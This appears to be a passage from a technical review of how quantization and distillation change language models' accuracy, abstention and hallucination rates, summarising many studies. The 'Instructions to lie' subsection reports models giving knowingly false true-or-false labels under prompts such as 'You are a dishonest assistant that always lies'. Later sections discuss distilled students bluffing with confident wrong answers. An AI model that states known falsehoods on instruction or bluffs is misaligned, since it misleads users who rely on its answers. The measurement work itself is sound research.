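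In a 2026 study by Wu and others, cited by Singh and colleagues, questions about popular subjects lost a larger share of their original accuracy than questions about obscure ones. The study tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters under eleven compression methods. Singh and colleagues see no conflict with the finding that rare facts suffer most, because Wu's study measured popularity by Wikipedia page views and because their own tests found little damage in models of that size. The measures of rarity do differ, but Migdał's model is even larger and lost its obscure facts first. An assessor who tests only obscure facts in a model of 8 billion parameters or more could therefore miss the questions where accuracy has fallen furthest.

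## Does a quantized model say more false things, or only know less?

After being rounded to 4 bits, one large model much more often wrote nothing checkable when asked about a person, a very small one invented far more software packages, and several did much worse at finding facts in long documents. Most studies don't count abstentions separately from wrong answers, so we can't tell from them how many lost facts turned into false statements. In this section, *hallucination* means a false answer, whether the model answers from memory or from a supplied text.

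### Three outcomes of a lost fact

Suppose a model's weights store the year a company opened, 1978, and rounding the weights removes that fact. When a user asks for the year, the model may respond that it doesn't know, or it may give another year. If the user supplies the company's annual report, the model no longer needs the stored fact, but it may mistakenly give the year of a merger mentioned in the report. A closed-book test can't detect errors in using a document because it doesn't supply one.

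Accuracy alone can't distinguish between the first two. Configuration A from the first section answered 600 of 1,000 closed-book questions correctly. Suppose it answers 60 fewer correctly after rounding.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 250 | 150 |
| Lost answers become abstentions | 540 | 250 | 210 |
| Lost answers become wrong answers | 540 | 310 | 150 |
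| Model also abstains on 50 questions it used to get wrong | 540 | 200 | 260 |

All three quantized versions are 54% accurate, but their error rates are 25%, 31% and 20%. The third is less accurate than the original but also produces fewer false statements.

### Does rounding make models abstain more?

The clearest closed-book evidence comes from Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues (2025), in *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* They had five Llama and Qwen models write biographies of 100 people from memory, then checked each factual claim against web searches. A reply with no checkable claim counted as an abstention and scored zero. Llama-3.1-70B abstained 29% of the time at 16-bit precision, 30% in FP8 and 52% in NF4, a 4-bit format from the popular bitsandbytes software library.

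Averaged over the five models, the factuality score fell by 1.3 to 2.1 points with three 4-bit methods, and only the NF4 drop was statistically significant. Mekala and colleagues attribute most of the decline to abstentions, so the 4-bit models mainly said less in this test. The score combines the accuracy and number of claims, so it can't show whether the biographies the models did write contained more errors.

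*Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that quantized models more often name software packages that don't exist. The rate rose moderately at 8 bits and sharply at 4 bits. On one set of programming tasks, a model with 0.5 billion parameters went from 53.58% at full precision to 98.78% at 4 bits. Because this model invented packages so often even at full precision, it is a poor guide to larger ones. The task also leaves little room to abstain, since an installation command has to name a package.

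*Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) does count abstentions separately, though it tests social bias and supplies a short text with each question. It covers ten models with up to 12 billion parameters, each in five 8-bit or 4-bit versions. One example describes a man and a woman at an engineering event and asks which of them is the engineer. "Unknown" is the right answer if the text doesn't identify the engineer; otherwise it is an unnecessary abstention.

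Of the 50 rounded versions, 26 gave fewer stereotyped answers than the original, and 20 of those also abstained more often when they didn't need to. The largest change was in an 8-bit version of SmolLM2 1.7B, whose stereotyped answers fell by 15 percentage points while its unnecessary abstentions rose by 16. Its accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 42.9%, because it also chose "Unknown" more often when that was correct, which made up for most of the right answers it lost.

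Qwen3 1.7B changed in the opposite direction at 4 bits, with more stereotyped answers and fewer unnecessary abstentions. The effect also depended on the prompt's wording, since unnecessary abstentions moved in the same direction under all five wordings in only 13 of the 50 versions. Paxton and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Rath and Maliakkal in which lower precision made models choose "Unknown" less often. An assessor therefore can't assume that a rounded model will be more cautious. No 2026 study appears to have made the same separate count for closed-book questions.

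### Judging statements true or false

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked seven models with 7 to 72 billion parameters to label statements "True" or "False". This format measures wrong judgements and doesn't let models abstain. The statements covered simple facts, such as which country a city is in, along with negated versions and pairs joined by "and" or "or". Another set contained 4,450 ambiguous or controversial claims.

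The table shows the share of correct labels for two of the models.

| Model and version | Plain | Negated | "And" | "Or" | Ambiguous claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 96.3% | 93.3% | 91.8% | 58.2% | 78.5% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 94.1% | 90.4% | 73.7% | 41.6% | 70.4% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 95.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 55.4% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 97.2% | 93.2% | 95.0% | 55.9% | 77.0% |
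| 4-bit AWQ | 95.1% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% | 76.0% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 96.8% | 93.4% | 94.9% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| 2-bit AQLM, 1x16 | 85.1% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 48.8% | 75.9% |
| 2-bit AQLM, 2x8 | 68.5% | 49.4% | 81.1% | 63.5% | 73.2% |

On plain and negated statements, all eleven 4-bit versions in the study stayed within 3 points of the original. Fu and colleagues conclude that rounding to 4 bits doesn't significantly affect performance on these statements or on the "and" pairs. But the AWQ version of Qwen2.5-14B lost 18 points on "and" pairs, while the GPTQ version gained slightly.

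That loss is too large to come from missing facts alone. The AWQ version judged plain statements with 94% accuracy. If it judged each half of a pair equally well, it would get both halves right about 88% of the time. It labelled only 73.7% of the pairs correctly, so it probably had trouble combining the two judgements. AWQ did much less damage to the other models, which suggests the problem lies more in this version than in the method.

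Fu and colleagues' description of the 2-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B contradicts their table. These versions were made with AQLM, which replaces small groups of weights with patterns from a stored list. The 1x16 version uses one long list, and the 2x8 version adds together patterns from two short ones. Fu and colleagues write that the 1x16 version deteriorated by up to 40% and that the 2x8 version reduced the damage. In their table, however, the 2x8 version is the one that fell to about the level of guessing on negated statements.

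The labels in the text are probably swapped. A 2x8 version of a Mistral model also fell to 52.7% on negated statements, while the 1x16 versions of three chat models with 70 billion parameters or more stayed above 94%. Anyone who relied on the text to choose a 2-bit format would pick the worse one.

### Written answers on TruthfulQA

Fu and colleagues also used both the multiple-choice and written-answer versions of TruthfulQA. Only the written version can show whether a model abstains. The first results column below shows the share of questions on which Llama-3.1-8B ranked the best answer first. The combined score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones.

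| Version | Multiple choice | True | Informative | Combined | True, with DoLa | Informative, with DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.6% | 60.1% | 27.5% | 16.5 | 64.1% | 37.6% |
| 4-bit AWQ | 36.5% | 59.6% | 23.3% | 13.9 | 60.8% | 28.9% |
| 4-bit GPTQ | 36.3% | 59.2% | 23.7% | 14.1 | 60.4% | 28.5% |
| 2-bit, 1x16 | 31.9% | 59.7% | 44.2% | 26.4 | 60.8% | 53.0% |
| 2-bit, 2x8 | 30.6% | 56.2% | 29.1% | 16.4 | 57.6% | 46.5% |

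The 1x16 version lost almost 7 points on multiple choice, but its combined score rose by 10 because it gave informative answers much more often. The share of true answers hardly changed.

At 4 bits, false answers rose by less than 1 point and informative answers fell by about 4, so the main change was again fewer informative answers. For Llama-2-13B, however, false answers rose from 32.2% to 35.3% with AWQ and 35.6% with GPTQ, or 26 to 28 more out of 817. Chance could explain part of a difference that small.

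DoLa, the decoding method that contrasts a model's layers, raised both written-answer scores in every version. Fu and colleagues conclude that it can offset the damage from rounding. The AWQ version with DoLa gave slightly more true answers than the original without it (60.8% against 60.1%), a difference of only about five answers. DoLa helped the original more, so a rounded version would still score lower if a provider used it on both.

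These scores depend heavily on the judge. Fu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which marked 39.9% of the original Llama-3.1-8B's answers false. Yu and colleagues used a different judge and measured 11.1% for the same model. They also found that DoLa increased the share of false answers, whereas Fu and colleagues found the opposite. GPT-4o marked more answers false than informative, so it must have marked at least 12% both false and uninformative. Its standard for an uninformative answer may therefore have been stricter, though other differences in set-up could also have contributed.

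Roig adds that TruthfulQA shows evidence of contamination, meaning some models may have seen its questions in training. If so, a model's score could fall after quantization partly because it has lost memorised answers.

### Instructions to lie

In a further experiment, Fu and colleagues put one of 18 instructions, including rewordings by GPT-4o, before each true-or-false statement. Some instructions asked for honesty, some were neutral, and some were deceptive, such as "You are a dishonest assistant that always lies". The models labeled statements accurately and consistently after honest and neutral instructions, but often gave false labels after deceptive ones.

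The deceptive instructions had the same effect on the quantized models as on the 16-bit originals. The paper's summary describes quantized models as very susceptible to misleading prompts, but the experiment doesn't show that quantization is the cause. It also tested obvious commands to lie, not subtly misleading questions from ordinary users.

The models still contained the facts. Fu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal values. With values from the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier was almost always right for both the original and the AWQ version, even under deceptive instructions. The false labels are therefore a different kind of failure from forgetting, and a provider could cause them through the system prompt without changing the number format.

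### Half a million evaluations

The strongest evidence in favour of quantized models comes from Red Hat, a software company. Its October 2024 article *We ran over half a million evaluations on quantized LLMs* reports that its quantized models show, on average, no discernible differences from the originals. Red Hat has a commercial interest in this result because it made the quantized models it tested, and the article promotes its product Red Hat AI.

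Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, tested quantized versions of Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters against the originals, which use the 16-bit BF16 format. On tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness, the 8-bit versions kept 99.75% of the original score on average, and those with 4-bit weights kept 99.36%.

TruthfulQA showed the largest relative loss of any test in the group. The 4-bit version of the 8-billion-parameter model scored 52.8%, down from 54.5%, keeping 96.88% of its original score, while the 405-billion-parameter model stayed at 65.3%. Kurtić and colleagues chose their quantization settings using this group of tests, so the losses may look smaller than they would on new questions. On a second, harder group that they had not used for tuning, the smallest 4-bit model kept 96.1% of its original score.

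These results are good evidence that careful rounding does little damage to general ability, especially in large models. They are weaker evidence about false statements because the published scores don't count abstentions separately and none of the tests focuses on obscure facts, which 4-bit models tend to lose first.

### Size, format and method

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, tested a wider range of model sizes, from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table shows changes in percentage points for four Llama 3 models, first in the average of six tests and then in TruthfulQA, one of the six. Where two GPTQ programs gave different results, the table shows both.

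| Parameters | FP8, average | FP8, TruthfulQA | 4-bit AWQ, average | 4-bit AWQ, TruthfulQA | 4-bit GPTQ, average | 4-bit GPTQ, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | −0.1 | −0.6 | −5.7 | −1.2 | −10.1 | −1.9 |
| 8 billion | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.8 | −2.2 | −1.3 / −2.3 | −0.4 / −3.6 |
| 70 billion | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 / −0.2 | −0.5 / −1.1 |
| 405 billion | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

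FP8 made little difference at any size, which broadly agrees with Roig's comparison of the two formats on long documents. The smallest model lost far more than the others at 4 bits. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 33.4% to 8.0% with GPTQ, but its TruthfulQA score fell by only 1.9 points. A stable multiple-choice truthfulness score therefore does not guarantee that a model still works well.

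Lee and colleagues conclude that quantized models often struggle with what they call hallucination detection. They measure this with TruthfulQA's MC2 score, which doesn't show what a model would write.

Part of the conclusion is based on comparing large quantized models with small unquantized ones. For example, both 4-bit versions of Llama-2-13B scored below the unquantized Llama-2-7B. But the unquantized Llama-2-13B also scored below it, at 43.95% against 45.32%, so quantization did not create that gap.

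The two teams also disagree about which quantization method works better. Lee and colleagues found that AWQ usually did better than GPTQ. Kurtić and colleagues found that the two performed almost equally on academic tests and that GPTQ did better in chat and programming. They attribute GPTQ's results to better sample text for calibration and better clipping of extreme values.

Studies disagree more about 8-bit integers. On the harder group of tests, Lee and colleagues' 8-bit integer version of the 405-billion-parameter model scored more than 10 points below its FP8 version. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the gap to less than 1 point by tuning the method. This supports Red Hat's claim that poor tuning explains some of the bad reputation of quantized models, but it also means the result applies only to versions made with similar care. In the table, two implementations of GPTQ lowered the same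 8-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score by 0.4 and 3.6 points.

### Long documents

Mekala and colleagues' main tests measure whether quantized models can still use text they are given. In RULER, a model must find facts hidden in a long passage. At about 8,000 tokens, every format did about as well as the original. At 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, most 8-bit versions lost less than 3 points, but some 4-bit versions lost much more.

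| Model | Loss with GPTQ, 4-bit | Loss with NF4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 21.2 points | 30.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | at least 3 points | 29.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | at least 3 points | 15.7 points |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 10.3 points | at least 3 points |

Across all the long-document and writing tests, the average loss was at most 0.8 points for either 8-bit method, 1.8 for AWQ, 2.7 for 4-bit GPTQ and 6.9 for NF4. NF4's poor result matters because it is the default 4-bit format in widely used software, including Hugging Face's library.

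Kurtić and colleagues also used RULER but measured a much smaller loss. Their 4-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B fell from 82.8% to 81.1%, while Mekala and colleagues found the 21-point loss shown above in the same quantized model. Kurtić and colleagues averaged over lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and over more kinds of task. Length alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because if a third of their tests had shown a 21-point loss and the rest none, the average would have fallen by 7 points instead of 1.7. Mekala and colleagues' choice of retrieval tasks, one of which requires copying a 32-character code exactly, must also have contributed.

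A second test, ONERULER, covers 26 languages and includes passages where the requested fact is missing and the model should say so. With NF4, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points at the longer lengths, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. The average combines passages with and without the fact, so we can't tell how much of the 59-point drop came from overlooking facts and how much from inventing them.

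Losses were larger in other languages than in English. NF4 lowered accuracy by 14 points in other widely used languages, while no 4-bit method lowered it by more than 4.6 points in English. An assessor who tests only short English documents could miss both problems.

### Similar items in a short text

Quantized models can misread short texts too. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) tested three models on texts that repeatedly change one detail about a person, such as a favourite colour or an occupation. The model has to give the latest value. Each model answered the same questions in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. The table shows accuracy at one difficulty level per model, where the scores were not close to perfect or zero.

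| Model | Values in the text | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 16 | 44.0% | 42.2% | 37.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 8 | 61.8% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

All three losses at 4 bits are far too large to be due to chance. The 8-bit losses for Mistral and Phi are also statistically significant, making this one of the few results to suggest that 8-bit rounding is not harmless.

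Almost every wrong answer was an earlier value from the same text. Across all the tests with words, the models gave an outdated value in 21.5% of cases at 16 bits and 24.6% at 4 bits. These are false answers, not abstentions, and a user could easily believe them because the values appear in the text. Similarly, a customer-service system that reads a file with several old addresses could give one of them as the current address.

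The effect did not extend to numbers. As changes to temperatures, prices or page counts accumulated, the 4-bit versions did slightly better relative to the 16-bit ones. Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati suggest that rounding blurs the distinctions between similar words, but they did not examine the models' internal values. They tested only bitsandbytes formats and models with up to about 7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for GPTQ, AWQ or larger models.

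An average over all difficulty levels, with words and numbers combined, would have hidden the problem. By that measure, Qwen's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 96.5%, and Phi's rose from 57.2% to 59.5%.

### Why the losses are so uneven

A simple model of rounding error can explain much of this pattern. Suppose the right answer scores 1 point higher than each rival answer, and rounding adds an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each lead. A single rival then overtakes the right answer about 2% of the time. If the text contains 64 similar rivals, at least one overtakes it 77% of the time. Halving the standard deviation reduces the 77% to 0.2%.

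The size of the quantization error depends on the bit width and the method. Larger models may lose less accuracy because more parts of the model contribute to each answer, so the errors partly cancel. The task and the length of the text determine how many plausible wrong answers there are and how much more probable the right one is. A 4-bit model can therefore match the original on ordinary questions but still fail on a long document. An 8-bit version has much smaller errors and usually handles both.

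The explanation doesn't predict that 4-bit versions would lose less performance with numbers than with words. Bit width, size and method together also can't explain why the losses of Llama-3.1 70B and Qwen-2.5 72B differed by about 60 points, since the two models were nearly the same size and used the same 4-bit format.

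## What does a distilled smaller model inherit from its teacher?

Unlike quantization or a change in decoding settings, distillation replaces the weights that the assessor tested with different ones, usually fewer, trained to imitate another model. These student models seem to pick up a teacher's reasoning more readily than its facts. But in the main experiment that holds the student's size constant, distillation lowers factual recall by only one or two points, much less than a smaller model usually loses because of its size. There is less evidence on whether imitation also makes a student assert things without having the facts to support them.

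In this section, *hallucination* means a false answer from memory, except in the studies of summaries and manuals, where it means a statement the source doesn't support.

### Two ways to imitate a teacher

In ordinary training, a model learns to give a high probability to each next token in real text. If the text names Canberra as the capital of Australia, only "Canberra" counts as right. A developer can also train the student on the teacher's probabilities at that point, such as 67% for Canberra, 24% for Sydney and 9% for Melbourne. The student then learns to match the teacher's probability for each answer.

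He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, combine the two signals in one loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, penalizes the student for giving the real next token a low probability. The second term measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. With *α* = 0 the student learns only from the text, and with *α* = 1 only from the teacher.

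The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Migdał used to compare quantized models with their original. A developer can compute it in two directions. With *t* for the teacher's probabilities and *s* for the student's, they are

$$D_{\text{forward}} = \sum_i t_i \log\frac{t_i}{s_i} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{reverse}} = \sum_i s_i \log\frac{s_i}{t_i}$$

Forward KL divergence mainly penalises a student for assigning too little probability to answers the teacher rates as likely, while reverse KL divergence mainly penalises it for assigning too much to answers the teacher rates as unlikely. Suppose the teacher splits nearly all its probability evenly between two answers and gives a third almost none, and a small student can only approximate this in one of two ways.

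| Model | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | – | – |
| Student that spreads its bets | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Student that commits | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Of the two students, the one that spreads its probability across answers has the lower loss under forward KL divergence, even though it gives a third of its probability to an answer the teacher considers very unlikely. Reverse KL divergence instead favors the student that concentrates on one answer, despite that student being far more certain than the teacher.

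The other way to distil a model needs only the teacher's text. The teacher answers a large set of prompts, and the developer fine-tunes the student on those answers. This works even if the developer can't see the teacher's probabilities, but it passes on less of the teacher's uncertainty. Suppose a teacher gives the right founding year of a company a probability of 40% and splits the rest among wrong years. A student trained to match those probabilities can learn that the year is uncertain. A single sampled answer gives only one year, which is wrong 60% of the time, and the text may not mark it as a guess.

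### Better reasoning, slower learning of facts

He et al. tested the first method on 1-billion-parameter students from OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. The teachers had 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and had already learned to follow instructions. Some students started from random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. Others started from a version already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained on 60 billion more. This later stage, mid-training, uses a smaller, selected body of text to improve particular abilities. Both groups used the same mixture of texts, so different data can't explain any difference in their results.

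In the early stage, a moderate amount of forward distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training it still improved reasoning, but plain distillation never matched ordinary training on recall, whatever the teacher's size, the direction of the divergence or the value of *α*. He and colleagues saw the same trends in SmolLM2, another family of small models.

The table gives the student models' average scores after mid-training and after post-training, the final stage, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Recall is the average of the TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA scores. Plain distillation here means the forward version with *α* = 0.5, and switch distillation is the remedy that He and colleagues propose.

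| Mid-training method | Reasoning, after mid-training | Recall, after mid-training | Reasoning, after post-training | Recall, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.1% | 30.3% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| Plain distillation, 7B teacher | 36.1% | 29.0% | 45.7% | 27.4% |
| Plain distillation, 13B teacher | 31.9% | 29.0% | 42.4% | 28.4% |
| Switch distillation, 7B teacher | 44.7% | 29.3% | 50.6% | 28.2% |
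| Switch distillation, 13B teacher | 42.1% | 29.3% | 48.0% | 28.9% |

Distillation reduces recall slightly. After mid-training, the student trained with plain distillation scored 1.3 points lower on recall than the ordinarily trained student, while reasoning gained 6 to 10 points. Most of the recall gap came from TriviaQA, where the distilled student scored about 54% and the ordinary one 56.7%. Post-training closed or reversed the gap, partly because the ordinary student forgot more at that stage. A customer who receives the finished model may therefore see no loss of recall from distillation.

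After mid-training, the student with the 7B teacher scored 49.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, compared with 43.6% for ordinary training, but it recalled fewer facts when it had to write the answer itself. An assessor who used only multiple-choice questions would have missed this loss and concluded that distillation had improved the student's knowledge.

### Why the teacher helps least with the remaining facts

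He and colleagues trace the loss to the teacher's uncertainty, which they measure by entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i t_i \log t_i$$

A teacher's entropy is about 0.1 when it gives one token 98% probability and another 2%, and 4.6 when it divides its probability evenly among 100 possible years. The teachers had lower entropy on mathematics and instructions than on general web text. Within every kind of text, they predicted the next token correctly more often when their entropy was low.

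The researchers then sorted factual questions into five equal groups by the 7B teacher's uncertainty, measured as entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pre-training, a student trained without a teacher had learned 67% of the facts in the group where the teacher was most certain and only 5% in the group where it was least certain. So the facts the student still lacked when mid-training began were mostly ones that the teacher couldn't produce with high certainty either.

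On the group with the highest entropy, distillation supplied only about half the usual learning signal for the right token. A short calculation shows where the half comes from. In ordinary training, the push on the right token's score is proportional to 1 − *s*. With the mixed forward loss it is

$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha t - s$$

When the student gives the right token almost no probability and *α* = 0.5, the push toward that token is 0.51 if the teacher gives it 2% and 0.95 if the teacher gives it 90%, compared with 1 in ordinary training. The "half" therefore depends on weighting the text and the teacher equally. With *α* = 0.3, the push in the 2% case would be about 0.7.

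This also explains why distillation did not cause this harm at the start of training. A new student still has to learn the easy facts, and the teacher's confident predictions help with those. Once the student has learned them, mostly hard facts remain. The teacher's predictions on these are uncertain, which weakens the clear signal from the training text.

Switch distillation removes that dilution by choosing a training method for each token. The student learns through reverse divergence on the fifth of tokens where the teacher's entropy is lowest, and only from the real text on the rest. After mid-training, students of either teacher had about 97% of the recall that ordinary training gives, and the best reasoning of any method tested. After post-training, their recall was slightly higher than with ordinary training.

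When He and colleagues chose the same number of tokens at random instead of by entropy, reasoning scores fell by 6.5 points and recall scores by 0.8. When they kept the entropy rule but replaced the teacher's probabilities with its single most probable token, recall rose by 1.3 points but reasoning fell by 6.4. No one else has yet tested the method. The students are far smaller than most commercial models, and the scores count only right answers, so they can't show whether a distilled student abstains or invents an answer when it lacks a fact.

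### More faithful summaries

Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, argue that distillation reduces hallucination. They fine-tuned three students with 7 or 8 billion parameters on Dolly, a set of instructions and answers, with and without a larger teacher's probabilities. The students then summarised news articles. Each comparison uses the same student, so the size difference between teacher and student can't distort it. The distilled Llama-2 student, however, also trained on answers the teacher wrote, so its results combine the effects of the teacher's probabilities and the teacher's answers.

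They argue that ordinary training makes a model overconfident because it treats the one word in the text as right and every alternative as wrong, even after an opening such as "The student did well in", where "physics" and "maths" would both fit. A teacher's probabilities give the alternatives some weight, so a student model trained on them should be less overconfident.

The table shows two automatic measures of whether the article supports the summary, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then with the strongest teacher influence tested. *Factual consistency* comes from a model that compares the summary with the article. *Factual rate* comes from a classifier based on how the student's attention is split between the article and its own text.

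| Student and articles | Factual consistency | Factual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 86.3 → 87.7 | 94.8 → 93.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, BBC | 73.8 → 76.2 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CNN/Daily Mail | 93.5 → 93.8 | 80.7 → 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBC | 79.2 → 80.9 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CNN/Daily Mail | 92.3 → 92.5 | 89.5 → 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBC | 76.0 → 77.6 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

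Factual consistency improved in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.4 points, but factual rate improved in three and worsened in three. Many of these changes are no larger than the spread between training runs with different settings, which was often 1 to 3 points. The results support a small gain in faithfulness on one measure, which is weaker than Nguyen and colleagues' claim that distillation significantly mitigates hallucination.

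A second comparison tested training on text written by a teacher. Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, trained Llama-3-8B to answer questions about a television from its manual. One version was trained on 416 questions and answers written by GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and another on 416 written by Llama-3-8B itself. GPT-4o cleaned both sets. Human judges read 100 replies from each version and found hallucinations in 9 from the version trained on GPT-4o's text and 7 from the version trained on Llama's own. The original Llama-3-8B had 13.

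With 100 replies, the difference between 9 and 7 is too small to be meaningful, and even the improvement on 13 could be chance. The stronger teacher brought no visible advantage. Lewis and colleagues suggest that a model learns better from text that resembles its own, which would offset the lower quality of the weaker teacher's answers. The cleaning by GPT-4o makes the comparison less clear, since it passed some of the stronger model's judgement to both students.

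### Why faithfulness and recall can part ways

A student can become more faithful to documents while learning fewer facts, because summarising a document and answering a closed-book question require different abilities. When a model summarises an article, the correct names and dates are in the text, and it has to learn to use them without adding anything. The teacher has the same text, so its predictions are probably confident, which gives the student a strong training signal. To answer a closed-book question, the student must have stored the answer, and the teacher's signal is weakest for the facts the student still lacks.

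Results from He and colleagues show both effects in the same student. With plain distillation from the 7B teacher, its mid-training score on DROP, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, rose from 29.8% to 41.9%, while its TriviaQA score fell from 56.7% to 53.9%. DROP also requires counting and arithmetic, so some of that gain comes from better reasoning rather than closer reading.

*Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models* (Cha and Cho, 2025) offers a more general reason. It distinguishes *precision*, whether the student's output is plausible, from *recall*, whether that output covers everything in the data (not whether the student remembers facts). In the paper's simplest experiment, the data form eight separate clusters, and the student can represent only one broad blob. When the student is trained directly on the data, the blob ends up in the middle, where there are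 hardly any points. If a teacher that concentrates on a few neighbouring clusters trains the student instead, the blob covers those clusters well and misses the others.

Cha and Cho score precision and recall by average log-probability, where values closer to zero are better. In their simple experiment, distillation improved precision from −20.26 to −0.70 and worsened recall from −2.64 to −42.45. They found the same pattern in language models when they distilled a 360-million-parameter teacher into a 135-million-parameter student. The pattern fits a student that writes safe summaries and loses rare facts, though neither experiment measured factual accuracy. The size of the effect depends on how selective the teacher is, and the teacher in the simple experiment was extremely selective.

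### Does a teacher's text teach a student to bluff?

A large teacher model stores facts that a small student doesn't. If the teacher's output gives 1978 as the year a company opened, the student is trained to produce that year whether or not it has stored the fact. Some researchers suspect that thousands of such examples train the student to give a specific answer to any question, even when it hasn't stored the answer. If they are right, distillation from text would raise the student's fabrication rate even if every answer in the teacher's output were true.

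The usual evidence comes from fine-tuning on new facts without a teacher model. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) trained a model on closed-book questions and varied the share of facts it didn't already know. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and once it had, it hallucinated more, in proportion to their share of the training examples. Stopping training early avoided most of the harm.

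In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before the fine-tuning. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. When they trained on known facts only, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

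Kaplan and colleagues found that teaching a model invented facts did more damage when the names in them were realistic, whereas any unknown fact should do similar damage if a habit of always answering caused these errors. The invented facts were about places and their countries, and the places had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. With a million facts, the model's accuracy on real places it had known fell by 39 points with realistic names and by at most 4 with codes. In a test with 10,000 facts, the loss shrank from 10.3 points to 7.2, 3.8 and 2.1 as the researchers made the names less realistic step by step.

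They conclude that new facts interfere with old ones whose internal representations are similar. A model that learns that Bergadena is in Greece becomes more likely to say that Milan is in Greece too. This is good evidence about why the model forgets, but it doesn't settle whether training also encourages bluffing, because the experiment only tested questions that the model had originally answered correctly. A model that had learned to bluff could still answer all of those and invent replies only to questions it had never been able to answer.

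A form of distillation also reduced the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on the question format, saved a copy, and used that copy as the teacher while training the original on new facts. The drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost all of the new facts. Because the teacher was an earlier copy of the student, matching its probabilities kept the student close to its earlier behavior. Distillation from a larger teacher isn't designed to do this, because it aims to move the student away from its starting point.

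### Tests with real teachers

Two later papers look at overconfidence in students that did learn from another model. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examines questions that students answered correctly before distillation and wrongly afterwards. On questions that require stored knowledge, the most common failure was a confident false answer. Students that failed this way gave the right answer at least once in 16 attempts but a wrong one most of the time, which means they were guessing without expressing uncertainty.

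The paper blames the teacher's reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check and so encourages a model to commit to an answer. On this account, the student inherits that habit without the knowledge behind it. The explanation is plausible, but the analysis covers only failures, so it can't show how often distillation causes them.

In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) studied how students lose uncertainty when they are trained on one sampled answer per question. Their students, small GPT-2 models that answered biomedical questions, gave a narrower range of answers than the teacher. When the students were trained on five teacher answers per question instead of one, their answers became somewhat closer in meaning to the reference answers, with similarity scores rising from 0.319 to 0.353.

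These results only weakly support the claim about bluffing. In another of Cui and Pei's experiments, the students' replies varied slightly more than the teacher's, which is the opposite of what overconfidence would produce. They describe the gain from several answers as a reduction in hallucination, but a reply can be close in meaning to the reference and still contain a wrong number. GPT-2 is also too old and small to be a good guide to current models.

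How the training text handles unanswerable questions may matter more than who wrote it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions as they learned to respond to unfamiliar examples. A student trained on the replies of a teacher that always answers would then do the same, and a developer could prevent this by including examples of "I don't know". Lewis and colleagues tried this by adding 100 examples in which the manual didn't contain the answer and the right reply was to say so. Appropriate abstentions rose from 26 to 31 of 100 replies, and the share of good replies rose from 82% to 91%.

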